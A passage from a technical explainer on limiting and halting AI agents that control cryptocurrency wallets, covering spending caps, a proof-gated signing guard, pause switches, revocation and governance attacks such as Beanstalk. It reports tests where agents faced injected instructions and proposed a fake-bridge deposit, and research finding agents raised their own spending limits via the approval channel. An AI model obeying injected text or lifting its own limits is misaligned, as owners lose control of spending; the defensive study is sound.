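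However, a server can use information that contracts don't have, such as a frequently updated list of fraudulent addresses. It can also add up an agent's spending on several blockchains, which two separate custody contracts cannot do. MetaMask offers to cover losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it judged safe, subject to its terms.

### Four levels of control

Alqithami ranks agent wallets in four levels, each of which is meant to include the controls of the level below:

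- **L0:** the agent has a private key and can sign anything.
- **L1:** a smart account restricts the agent with session keys, allowlists and fixed spending limits.
- **L2:** software off the blockchain also vets each proposal, and a simulation of the transaction is compulsory before signing.
- **L3:** secure hardware protects the key, or several parties share it, and high-value actions need approval from more than one party.

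Alqithami describes the risk at L0 as catastrophic if an attacker takes over the agent, and the risk at L3 as very low unless several layers fail together. These are judgements and are not based on measured losses. The ranking is still useful as a checklist because it shows that sophisticated key storage does not replace a spending limit.

Real designs don't always follow the levels in order. MetaMask's server wallet combines L3 hardware with server-side limits. One of Alqithami's sample configurations, for a trading agent meant to respond within 100 milliseconds, splits the key among three parties and requires two of them to sign, which is an L3 control. But it makes simulation optional, although L2 requires it.

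Shared signing also helps only if the right party has a veto. Suppose one of the parties is a policy service that does not sign payments that break the rules. If every signature needs the service's share of the key, forbidden payments cannot go out, but no other payment can go out while the service is offline. Alqithami observes that the policy is only advisory if the remaining parties can sign without the service.

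Compulsory simulation, the main addition at L2, shows what a transaction would do if the network executed it immediately. The network executes it later, so the actual result may differ.

### When the blockchain changes after the check

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this problem state drift. The wallet's check is correct when it is made, but the blockchain changes before the transaction executes. For example, a wallet may simulate a currency swap and find a fair price, but other traders get in first and the price worsens. A contract's administrator may replace its code after the wallet checks it but before the swap executes. A token's owner may also raise the transfer fee between the check and the payment.

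When an agent pays for sample parts in stablecoins, little can differ from what was expected. If the token charges no fee, the supplier receives the full 180 dollars that leave the account. The danger is greater when an agent trades, because the amount it receives depends on prices and contracts that other people can change.

Ghosh's system, PGS, puts a program called the guard between the agent and the signing key. The guard simulates each proposed transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and applies fixed rules. For example, money sent to ordinary accounts may go only to approved payees, and no untrusted address may keep a token allowance afterwards. The guard then checks whether the wallet would lose too much value.

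For each asset *a*, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, πₐ the amount credited as a payment to an approved payee, and pₐ the price. The unexplained loss *L* and the value sent out *V* are

$$L=-\sum_a \Delta_a p_a-\sum_a \pi_a p_a, \qquad V=\sum_a \bigl(\max(-\Delta_a,0)-\pi_a\bigr)p_a$$

A transaction passes if

$$L \le sV+f \quad\text{and}\quad W_{\text{spent}}+L \le W_{\max}$$

In the tests, *s* was 3%, *f* was 25 dollars and the budget for a whole session, W_max, was 5,000 dollars. W_spent is the session's loss so far. An 800-dollar payment to an approved supplier counts as zero loss because the money is accounted for.

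For example, suppose the agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC for WETH, a token version of ETH, at a price of 2,500 dollars per WETH. In simulation the wallet receives 3.98 WETH, worth 9,950 dollars, so *L* is 50 dollars. The rule allows a loss of up to 325 dollars (3% of 10,000 dollars, plus 25 dollars), so the swap passes.

An ordinary simulation check would now let the wallet sign. Before it signs, PGS writes post-conditions, which must hold after the transaction has run. PGS allows a 1% shortfall in incoming assets, so here the wallet must receive at least 3.9402 WETH. The wallet may send no more than 10,000 USDC, and none of its other tracked balances may fall.

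The guard must then show that any result within these bounds complies with the policy, even if its price data are off by 0.5% in either direction. In the worst case, USDC is worth 1.005 dollars and WETH 2,487.50 dollars. The wallet would then lose about 249 dollars, and the rule would allow a loss of up to about 326. The guard uses a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample to a logical formula. The solver finds none, so the guard signs.

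The smart account runs the swap and checks the post-conditions in one atomic transaction. If other traders have moved the price so far that the wallet would get only 3.7 WETH, the transaction reverts. The wallet keeps its 10,000 USDC, but the gas must still be paid for.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ghosh proves that this method is sound. Let *c* be the list of minimum balance changes. Suppose the solver has established that

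$$\forall p\in[\underline p,\overline p]\;\;\forall \Delta\ge c:\quad L(\Delta,p)\le sV(c,p)+f\;\land\;W_{\text{spent}}+L(\Delta,p)\le W_{\max}$$

In words, the loss stays within both limits for every price in the allowed band and every outcome at least as good as the minimum. The theorem states that if the wallet's checked transaction finishes without reverting, its actual outcome obeys the policy. Credited payees have received at least the promised amounts, checked allowances are within their caps, and contracts the wallet owned still belong to it. This holds whatever happened on the blockchain between simulation and execution.

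The wallet compares its balances before and after the transaction and reverts the transaction unless the changes are at least *c*. Nothing else can happen on the blockchain during an atomic transaction. Together, these facts prove that any transaction that completes falls in the range the solver has already checked.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- the guard works correctly and the agent cannot use the signing key without it;
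- the wallet contract performs its checks correctly;
- the token contracts report true balances;
- true prices lie within the band;
- the policy expresses what the owner wants.

The guarantee does not cover every asset or action. For example, the guard does not track collectible tokens. It also misses permissions that a key signs off-chain, because these are not part of the transaction it checks. *SoK* describes such signed permits as an established way to authorise token spending, so a real deployment would need to control them separately.

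The contract enforces the minimum results, or post-conditions, of one transaction. The guard, about 300 lines of Python running off the blockchain, chooses those minimums and tracks the session budget. An intruder who controlled the guard could therefore sign a transaction with useless post-conditions. A daily cap in the smart account would still limit the damage, so simple limits like this are worth keeping beneath the more complex ones.

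The test wallet also has a function that skips the post-conditions, and an agent with the signing key could call it. An ERC-4337 validation function could reject any operation that skips these checks, but Ghosh leaves this integration to future work.

### How well the limits held in tests

Ghosh tested PGS on 260 scripted scenarios, ten variants each of 26 situations, in a simulated market. In 140 of them, an attacker facing an undefended wallet would profit or take over a contract that the wallet owned. The other 120 were harmless. Ghosh designed both the scenarios and the defence, so the percentages do not predict how many real attacks PGS would stop.

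| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with policy check | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| PGS without receipt checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| PGS | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The allowlist did better than simulation partly because most of the attacks used contracts that were not on it, and it would have done worse if more of them had used approved contracts. It also blocked legitimate trades at an unfamiliar exchange, so it allowed fewer of the harmless scenarios.

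The 50 scenarios in which the blockchain changed after the check matter most for the theorem. Simulation missed all 50 and the allowlist missed 40. With PGS, 40 of the transactions reverted and the other ten went through with no gain for the attacker. In those ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions in advance but found no profitable trade within the 1% slack, given the exchange's fees. Ghosh cautions that this result depends on the market and the trade sizes. In general, a well-informed trader might extract up to about 1% of what the wallet receives.

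Ten of the drift scenarios involved a payment in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee at the last moment. The wallet sent exactly the intended amount, but the payee received only 10–70% of it. A check on the wallet's own balance cannot detect this, so PGS also checks what the payee receives. An independent audit found that an earlier version lacked this protection. With the receipt checks switched off, all ten attacks succeeded.

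Ghosh also asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review transactions from 120 of the scenarios. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for PGS on the same set. It caught a fake exchange in one case out of five without simulated results and in all five with them. But when an attacker planned to replace a contract's code after the check, adding the simulation raised the model's approvals from two in five to five in five, because the simulation accurately showed the effects of the original code but not of its replacement. Five cases are too few to establish a rate.

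Language models did better when they ran the wallet themselves. In 20 episodes, 12 of which included injected instructions, they ignored or declined most attempts to trick them. But both models tested proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moves tokens to another blockchain, and PGS refused it. PGS would also refuse a deposit into a genuine bridge, because in both cases money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back immediately. The owner would have to approve genuine bridges by name, and the protection would then depend on the accuracy of that list.

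The post-conditions added a median of about 41,000 units of gas, nearly twice what a plain transfer uses. With ETH at 2,500 dollars and gas at 10 gwei, they cost about 1.03 dollars, or half a percent of a 200-dollar payment. The guard took about 0.16 seconds to decide. Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions drift between check and execution, so it is hard to tell how many owners would find the protection worth the price.

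### Nine losses within the rules

PGS failed to prevent nine of the 140 harmful scenarios. In all nine, the agent made a long series of swaps at an exchange that kept slightly too much of each one. A typical swap lost about 1.8% of its value. On 10,000 dollars, that is a loss of 180 dollars, and the rule allows up to 325. No check on a single transaction could refuse these swaps without also refusing legitimate trades with similar costs.

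Only the session budget stopped the losses from growing. In each of the nine scenarios, the attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760, just under the $5,000 limit. Without a defence, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. In the tenth variant, PGS refused the first swap because it was too costly. The budget resets each session, so an attacker who could repeat the scheme in ten sessions might take nearly $50,000.

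A smaller budget would stop such a drain sooner, but ordinary trading also uses up the budget, because PGS counts fees and price effects as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, which came in three of the sessions after 23 to 31 transactions. When Ghosh let the simulated exchanges' prices drift from the guard's fixed price data, only 155 passed. Ghosh suggests increasing the budget with the volume of trade, or measuring losses against the expected cost of each transaction.

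## How does a contract halt a running workflow, and how long does it take?

A budget limits how much an agent can lose but doesn't fix the cause of the loss. Suppose the purchasing agent may also buy credit reports on suppliers, at 50 dollars each, from a seller on its allowlist. Its software loses track of the reports it already has, and the agent starts buying the same report every two seconds, each time under a new order number. Every payment meets the contract's rules. Unless it reaches a limit, the agent will keep paying until somebody notices, decides to stop it and gets a stop order onto the blockchain.

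### Ways to stop the payments

Five mechanisms can cut off an agent's money. They differ in who can use them and in how much else they stop.

| Mechanism | Who triggers it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause switch | Anyone the contract lists as able to pause it | Calls to the functions that check the switch | The contract's other functions and the agent's other accounts |
| Key revocation | The account's owner | Requests signed with that key | Other keys, and token allowances the key has already granted |
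| Expiry | Nobody, because the time simply runs out | Requests that run after the deadline | The same as with revocation |
| Circuit breaker | A payment that would cross a threshold, or monitoring software | The functions that the programmer connected to it | Losses too slow to trip it |
| Issuer freeze | The company that issues the token | Transfers of that token to or from an address | All other tokens and contracts |

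The manager would probably use the pause switch, which also stops any other agent that pays through the same function. The pause should not cover the function that returns the company's money. If it did, the company would have to unpause the contract to recover the remaining balance, which would let the agent pay again.

Revoking a key is more selective, since other agents can keep using their own keys. The smart account looks up its valid keys whenever it checks a request, so a payment that the agent signed before the revocation fails if it reaches the account afterwards. Any token allowance granted with the revoked key remains in force because it is recorded in the token's contract. The recipient can still spend it until the owner cancels it separately.

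A short expiry can work as a dead man's switch. The manager's software could issue the agent a key that lasts ten minutes and replace it every five minutes while everything looks normal. If that software crashes or the office loses its internet connection, the agent's key expires within ten minutes. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that such credentials limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing its controller. They also list renewable credentials among the things a hostile agent might keep after a stop. If the agent can renew the key itself, it can keep its access indefinitely.

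A circuit breaker trips when too much money leaves in a given period, such as an hour. When a payment would push the hour's total over the threshold, the code has to set "paused" to true, skip the transfer and let the transaction finish normally. An easy mistake is to set "paused" and then revert the payment. The revert cancels everything in the transaction, including the change to "paused", so a slightly smaller payment could still go through a moment later.

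A breaker that allows five payments an hour would stop the repeated purchases after ten seconds, with 250 dollars spent. It is this fast because the contract checks the limit during each payment, without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. The same breaker would also block an agent's sixth payment in an hour when all six were legitimate. Monitoring software outside the contract can look for subtler signs of trouble, but it then has to send a pause transaction and wait for a block to include it.

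The bicycle maker can only request the last mechanism, a freeze by the stablecoin's issuer. The contracts behind the big stablecoins let the issuer block particular addresses, so Circle could freeze the USDC in the agent's account or in the thief's account that received it. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that until recently Circle acted only after a court order, which could arrive too late to matter. Even without that requirement, an issuer is unlikely to hurry over $1,800 worth of credit reports. It could also freeze the bicycle maker's own funds.

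### Detection, decision, block, finality

Unless a contract halts itself, a stop order goes through four stages. Someone or something detects the problem, a person or a program decides to act, the network includes the order in a block, and the block reaches finality.

Detecting the problem can take far longer than any other step in halting a workflow. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed and cost $47,000 in language model fees. The system spent only about three dollars a minute, but it had no budget, no stop conditions and no live cost monitoring.

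The network's share of the delay is much shorter and easier to predict.

| Network | Time between blocks | Usual time to finality |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 12 seconds | About 15 minutes |
| Base | 2 seconds | About 20 minutes |
| Solana | 0.4 seconds | About 13 seconds |
| Hyperledger Fabric | About 0.4 seconds for a whole contract check in Jan and colleagues' test | Immediate once the members commit the transaction |

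The figures for the three public networks are typical of 2025. Base is a layer-2 network, which runs transactions itself and then posts a record of them to Ethereum, so its transactions must wait for Ethereum's finality. In September 2025, Solana's validators approved Alpenglow, a redesign meant to cut the network's finality time to about 0.15 seconds.

A stop order takes effect as soon as the network runs the block that contains it. Waiting for finality only rules out the small chance that the network replaces that block with another. A gateway that reads the contract before sending an email should stop as soon as a pause appears, since a mistaken halt loses only a few minutes of work. It should wait for finality before acting on an approval, since it cannot take an email back. On Ethereum, this would delay each email by about 15 minutes, which is a good reason not to keep email approvals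 there.

### How much can the agent spend before it stops?

Let *C* be the amount the agent may still spend under its caps, *r* its rate of spending, and *T* the time from the first bad payment until the stop order takes effect. Then

$$\text{loss} \le \min(C,\; rT), \qquad T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{include}}$$

Suppose a monitoring program takes 30 seconds to flag the repeated purchases, the manager takes another 30 to confirm the halt, and the order waits 12 seconds for an Ethereum block. During this 72-second delay, the agent spends 50 dollars every two seconds, making 36 payments totaling 1,800 dollars, give or take one payment depending on when the clock starts. If the agent has a daily cap of 1,000 dollars and has not yet spent any of it, the contract rejects the twenty-first payment 40 seconds in, before the manager has confirmed the halt.

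A faster blockchain would hardly reduce the loss. On Base, the delay falls to 62 seconds and the uncapped loss to 1,550 dollars, and on Solana the loss is about 1,510 dollars. Replacing the manager with a program that detects the problem and sends the order within five seconds would cut the loss on Ethereum to 425 dollars, but the program will sometimes halt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

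The least reliable number in the bound is *r*. An agent stuck in a loop may spend at a steady rate, but a thief who controls an agent will spend as fast as possible, perhaps everything in one transaction. When thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance of about $6.36 billion in October 2026, most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to an analysis in The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). That is millions of dollars a second. The second term of the bound is useless against such an attacker unless the contract limits the rate, for example by accepting only one payment every ten minutes.

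The cap *C* has to include any allowance that refills during the delay and the caps on any other wallets the agent has.

### When a payment overtakes the stop order

A pause is an ordinary transaction and has to wait with the others. On Ethereum, validators, or the specialist firms that assemble blocks for them, order the transactions in each block and generally put those with higher fees first. If the manager sends the pause while three of the agent's payments are waiting, the payments may well run before it. The agent could also get a later payment ahead of the pause by offering a higher fee.

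Anyone can read Ethereum's public pool of waiting transactions, so a thief with the agent's key may see the stop order before it takes effect and have a few seconds to take what is left. The owner can offer a high fee for the stop order or send it privately to a firm that assembles blocks, but neither guarantees that it will run before the thief's transaction. If each of the agent's requests is valid for only 30 seconds, a payment stuck behind others soon fails even without the stop order.

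Once the pause runs, all calls fail, even those the agent signed before the pause. Overtaking can therefore do damage only through calls that run before the pause, and the spending cap limits that damage too.

### Four emergency halts

Emergency halts on real blockchains have mostly dealt with thefts from exchanges, not AI agents. The same mechanism can halt an agent workflow, though, and people recorded what happened minute by minute because the sums were large.

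On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. They took more than $100 million across nine networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Balancer's automatic emergency system, from the security company Hypernative, had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every pool of the newer "v6" type that could still be paused was frozen.

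The older "v5" pools stayed open because their code allowed a pause only during a fixed period after launch. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025) quotes Balancer's statement that many of the pools "were outside the pause window." The time limit protects depositors from an administrator locking up their money years later, but here it meant that nobody could stop the theft at the pools themselves.

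ForkLog reports that the v5 pools took most of the damage and that the automatic pause spared the v6 pools from heavy losses. Both types of pool had the same flaw, so comparing them is about as close as real events come to a controlled test of a pause switch. However, the attackers may have gone to the older pools first for reasons unrelated to the pause. The 20 minutes are also counted from the first alert, so they leave out however long the theft went unnoticed.

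One of the nine networks went further. About two hours after the attack began, Berachain's validators halted their entire blockchain.

After the theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, on 22 May 2025, Sui's validators froze $160 million by changing a configuration file in their software so that it rejected transactions from the attacker's wallet. Blockworks reports that they needed no vote to do this. Sui's software already had a built-in list of blocked addresses. A commentator argues in wublock's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* that without that list the freeze would have come too late, even though Sui had only 113 validators to contact.

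Returning the money took longer than freezing it. Validators with more than 90% of the staked funds voted to change the blockchain so that the frozen assets, by then worth $162 million, could go back to their owners. The vote was planned to last a week but closed after two days, on 29 May, according to The Defiant's *Sui validators vote to restore $162 million to hacked Cetus users*.

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 is the best-documented issuer freeze. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, gives the times in New York:

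- Just after 4:00 pm, the attackers began to drain Binance's wallets.
- At 4:38, the security researcher Taylor Monahan contacted Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT.
- Less than 30 minutes later, Tether and Circle began to freeze funds.
- At 5:18, Circle's chief executive announced that the company had frozen more than $800 million.
- About seven minutes after that, Tether's chief executive announced a figure of more than $1.5 billion.

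Most of the money left within 20 minutes. If those were the first 20, the theft was largely over before Monahan sent the message. The issuers froze stolen coins that the thieves had not yet exchanged for something else, but they did not stop the payments out of Binance. By Binance's count on 3 November, it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion affected, or 45%. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) put the amount the attacker still held at roughly $2.4 billion.

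Thieves who swap their coins quickly can escape an issuer freeze almost completely. Of the $387.5 million that attackers took from another exchange, Bitget, the two issuers froze only $318,000, less than 0.1%. White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* explains that the attackers had swapped nearly all the rest into cryptocurrencies that have no issuer.

Halting a whole blockchain is harder to evade, but it stops every user. In 2026 an attacker took control of applications on Neutron, a small blockchain linked to the larger Cosmos Hub. Validators paused Neutron and then Cosmos Hub, which stayed down for about 24 hours. The attacker had already moved $1.8 million to Ethereum, according to White in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

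A bicycle maker with a faulty purchasing agent cannot expect validators to stop a blockchain for it, so it has to rely on the switches, expiry dates and circuit breakers it built in beforehand. It should check whether any of these can lapse, as Balancer's did.

### What carries on after the halt

Suppose the pause takes effect at 14:01, after the purchasing agent has emailed an order to one supplier and paid a deposit to another. The second agent, which checks the customs paperwork, has also begun work with its own wallet and passwords. The pause reverts the purchasing agent's next payment, but it doesn't recall the email, return the deposit or affect the second agent.

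Zhu and Wang describe how an owner can wrongly believe a workflow has halted. An agent's task places a message in a work queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The owner then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees the agent's process exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker on another computer can still pick it up and turn the reservation into an order.

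Their solution separates two events that are easy to confuse. The "cut" is an entry in a central record that withdraws the agent's authority, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it. The cut alone does not stop work that is already on its way, so each outside service also has to set up a barrier of its own and reject any later request that depends on the old authority. Write *k* for an action that service *p* accepts under that authority, and *b*ₚ for the service's barrier. The rule is

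$$k \text{ accepted by } p \;\Rightarrow\; k \prec_p b_p$$

where ≺ₚ means "comes earlier in *p*'s own log". An email that the mail server accepts after the cut but before its barrier is allowed, as long as the server reports it. The halt is complete only when all the barriers are up and somebody has accounted for every action accepted before them and every message in transit. If a service cannot supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and no amount of waiting turns that into a success.

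A custody contract's payment function reads the "paused" value directly, so for payments from that contract the cut and the barrier are the same event. The mail server and the database each need their own barrier, and halting the whole workflow takes as long as the slowest barrier.

Zhu and Wang tested the idea on simulated services. Two runs with only a cancellation and one with only a cut let a late action through, while the runs that also had barriers rejected it. All 17 test cases came out as the design predicts, which shows that the protocol works as specified, but the tests did not measure how often late actions happen in practice. The proofs assume a complete list of the services the agent can reach.

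The second agent may also check paperwork for other clients, so shutting down its whole account would stop their work too. Zhu and Wang's protocol records whose permission each job relies on. A job that another client has fully authorised can continue after a fresh check, but the bicycle maker's job cannot continue under that client's permission.

### Gateways that miss the message

A gateway that keeps its own copy of an agent's permissions can continue to use that copy after the owner has revoked them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, reproduced this failure on 16 rented servers. Eight gateways guarded a file store and a database, and two relay servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The team blocked the link between one relay and its gateways, left everything else working, and then revoked the agent's permission.

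Both relays confirmed that they had received and stored the revocation, but it never reached the four gateways behind the blocked link, and 112 of the 225 test calls went on to change real files and database rows. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of servers. The team had assigned 112 calls to those four gateways, so the share of almost exactly half reflects the test set-up and doesn't show how often revocations fail. The owner had no way to tell that four gateways would not apply the revocation, because the evidence up to the moment the relays stored it would have been identical if all eight had been about to do so.

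Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only on stronger evidence:

$$\text{Complete}(W) = C_0 \land \bigwedge_{g}\bigl(C_4(g) \land C_5(g,W)\bigr)$$

*C*₀ means the issuer has recorded the revocation, *C*₄(*g*) means gateway *g* has started refusing calls, and *C*₅(*g*, *W*) means no forbidden action has passed through *g* during an observation period *W*. The omitted stages, *C*₁ to *C*₃, cover queueing, delivery and storage.

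The team also ran a live agent on the language model GPT-4.1 mini. The agent chose each call after seeing the result of the last. The gateways refused all 31 of its further calls when they enforced the revocation. When a relay had stored the revocation but enforcement had failed, 344 calls went through and made 145 changes.

A custody contract does not have this problem, since it holds the only copy of the rule and reads it at every call, but an approval contract does. If the bicycle maker's mail gateway checks the "paused" value once a minute, the agent can send email for up to a minute after the halt, and for much longer if the gateway loses its connection to the blockchain and keeps using its last reading. No protocol can send the halt to a disconnected gateway. The owner can set the gateway to refuse everything once its last reading is more than, say, two minutes old, but then an ordinary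 network fault will also stop the company's email.

### The model and its unfinished work

The language model may still be running after a contract blocks a payment. It receives an error message instead of a receipt, and it may try again, look for another way to pay or move on to a different part of the task. The software that runs the loop has to stop the model, and *Stop Means Stop* found that stop functions in common agent frameworks do not always stop actions already under way.

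Even a well-built monitor has trouble stopping a model in the middle of a call. Ye and Tan propose contracts for agents that are formal specifications and not programs on a blockchain. They set budgets for things like time, web searches and tokens, the small pieces of text in which providers measure a model's work. The amount of a payment is part of the request, so a custody contract can refuse a payment that would break the limit. Nobody knows how many tokens a model call will use until it ends, so the monitor can only check the budget between calls. If *B* is the budget and *m* is the most that one call can use, an agent that makes one call at a time can reach

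$$\text{total} < B + m$$

because the monitor may allow a last call when the agent has used just under *B*. An owner who needs a firm ceiling has to set the budget lower by *m*. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

The budgets still seem useful against loops. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one that wrote code and one that reviewed it. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With no budget and up to six rounds, they used 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems with the tighter limits and 60.0% without them, a difference that could be chance in a sample of this size or a real effect of the limits. Since average use was so far below 50,000, the token limit can rarely have halted anything. Token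 use probably fell because of the limit on rounds and because the agents could see how much of their budget was left.

A halt can also leave a step half done, because a workflow, unlike a blockchain transaction, is not atomic. The pause may come after the agent has paid a deposit but before it has entered the order in the database, so the bicycle maker has a claim to 2,000 brackets that is missing from its records. Or the agent may have already promised a supplier a deposit by email, and the supplier will be waiting for money that the contract now blocks.

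Someone has to compare the payments on the blockchain with the emails and the database before work resumes. An agent that restarts from the beginning may order the brackets a second time. The contract won't pay twice for the same order number, so it will block the duplicate deposit if the agent reuses the original number, but not if the agent generates a new one, as it did with the credit reports.

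## Who can change the rules and permissions while a workflow runs?

Before the purchasing agent starts work again, the bicycle maker will want to add a rule against buying the same credit report twice. Nobody can edit the contract's code once the programmer has published it on the blockchain. Any change has to use a mechanism the programmer built in beforehand, and whoever controls that mechanism can change the agent's limits.

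### How a fixed program gets new rules

The simplest way to change a rule is for the manager to overwrite a stored value, such as the maximum deposit, in one transaction. This works only for changes the programmer foresaw. If the contract has no setting for repeated reports, the manager cannot add one this way.

Permissions are usually stored in a role table, which lists the accounts that hold each role. The purchasing agent's account might be a "payer" and the manager's an "administrator", and each function first checks the caller's role. The most important role is the one that can edit the table, because an account that can assign roles can give itself any of them.

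A rule that nobody foresaw needs new code. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) explains that programmers allow for this by splitting the contract in two. A proxy contract holds the stored values and the address of a separate logic contract. When the agent requests a payment from the proxy, the proxy runs the logic contract's code on the proxy's own storage. To add the rule about credit reports, the bicycle maker publishes a new logic contract and replaces the old address in the proxy with the new one. The 5,000 dollars and the allowlist stay in the proxy, and the agent keeps calling the same address, but its next payment runs the new code.

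Anyone who can replace the logic contract can override the spending cap, the allowlist and the pause switch, since the new code could send the whole balance to a stranger. This is the most powerful permission in the system, and an owner who inspects only the current code will miss it.

*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that upgradeable proxies made up 3% of 44 million contracts, or about 1.3 million. Because this count weights an abandoned experiment the same as a major stablecoin, it is poor evidence of how much money depends on replaceable code.

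Upgrades can also break software that relied on the old version. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) lists bug fixes and new features among the reasons for upgrading, and warns that a new version may no longer work with the contracts that call it. Software off the blockchain can break too. If an upgrade renames the function the mail gateway calls to read the "paused" value, the gateway will get an error at its next check. Whether it then stops sending emails or continues depends on how its programmer handled errors.

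### Fast changes and slow changes

If one key controls all of these routes, a thief needs to steal only that key. A multi-signature account requires several keys, for example any two of three held by the manager, the finance director and the company's lawyer. The drawback is that anyone who needs to make a change at three in the morning must find a second keyholder to approve it.

The people who approve changes also have to be out of the agent's reach. *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers found agents could raise their own spending limits when they could reach the approval channel.

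Projects with many users often let token holders vote on changes, with one vote per token. They may add a timelock, a mandatory delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. During the delay, anyone can read the pending change on the blockchain and object to it or withdraw their money.

A timelock protects people only if it lasts longer than they need to notice a harmful change, decide what to do and get a transaction into a block, so there is reason to make it long. But a long timelock also slows the owner's response to an emergency. The agent that bought a credit report every two seconds was spending 25 dollars a second. If it had no cap and the only remedy were a rule change with a one-day timelock, it could spend 2.16 million dollars before the change took effect.

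Designers can ease this conflict by making it quick to reduce an agent's powers and slow to increase them. The bicycle maker might choose these settings:

| Change | Who approves it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pause payments | The manager, the finance director or monitoring software, acting alone | None |
| Remove a supplier or lower a limit | The manager or the finance director, acting alone | None |
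| Resume payments | Two of the three keyholders | None |
| Add a supplier or raise a limit | Two of the three keyholders | One day |
| Replace the logic contract | Two of the three keyholders | One week |

The table's division between safe and risky changes is approximate. A dishonest manager could remove every supplier except a friend's company. Fixing a flaw in the payment code requires a new logic contract, so the company would have to either keep payments paused for a week or accept a shorter delay for every upgrade, including a malicious one.

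### How a borrowed majority took over Beanstalk

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project governed by token holders, had a fast route for urgent changes. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), its emergency function would carry out a proposal once 24 hours had passed and about two-thirds of the voting power supported it. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this function to take the project's assets:

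1. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) explains that an elaborate form of proxy hid what it would really do.
2. The attacker waited for the 24 hours to pass.
3. They took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, and if they don't, the network reverts the transaction as if the loan had never existed.
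4. The loan gave them about 80% of the voting power, which they used to approve the proposal and carry it out.
5. They moved the assets to themselves and repaid the loan.

The borrowing, voting, theft and repayment all happened in one transaction, according to a survey of stablecoins titled *SoK*. Another survey titled *SoK*, on attacks against token-governed projects, reports about $182 million in damage and about $76 million in profit for the attacker. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* reports a profit of more than $180 million, apparently because it counts the project's entire loss as the attacker's gain.

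Beanstalk had a 24-hour delay before the vote but none between approval and execution, so the delay could help only someone who read the proposal closely enough to see through the disguise. Atomic transactions keep the custody contract's running total correct, but here they helped the attacker. If the vote had failed, the whole transaction would have been reversed, including the loan, and the attacker would have lost little more than the gas fee.

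*Balancing Security and Liquidity* attributes the Beanstalk attack to the rule that let newly acquired tokens vote immediately. Counting only tokens that voters had held since the previous day would have made the flash loan useless. A timelock after the vote would have given users time to withdraw, but it would have been weaker protection because the attacker could still have won. Beanstalk afterwards put a multi-signature wallet in charge as a human safeguard.

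Two years earlier, *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had already described a flash-loan attack on votes cast with MKR, the token that governed the lending project Maker. It reported that one lender charged 0.09% per flash loan, so borrowing $1 billion would cost $900,000.

A holding period doesn't protect a minority from a majority willing to wait it out, either. According to the survey of attacks, the owners of most of the voting tokens can usually pass any proposal, including one that shares out the treasury among themselves. The bicycle maker's 5,000 dollars would not attract such an effort, but the combined money of thousands of companies might if they all used the same wallet contract and token holders could vote to upgrade it.

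### A rule change in the middle of an order

Suppose the purchasing agent emails a supplier at 10:00 and promises a deposit of $800. At 10:20 the manager lowers the maximum deposit from $1,000 to $500. The agent sends the payment at 10:30, and it reverts because the contract checks the maximum when the payment runs. It would revert even if the agent had signed it before the change. The manager now has to pay the supplier another way or explain why the deposit isn't coming.

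The programmer could instead have the contract record a rule version when the agent opens an order. An order opened at 10:00 under version 3 would keep version 3's limit of 1,000 dollars, and only later orders would have the lower limit. Suppliers could then rely on the terms they were offered. But if the manager lowered the limit because the agent was misbehaving, the old limit would still apply to every open order, and an agent that could open orders freely might accumulate many of them under the old rules. Old versions therefore need an expiry date, and a pause or the removal of a supplier should apply to every order, whatever its version.

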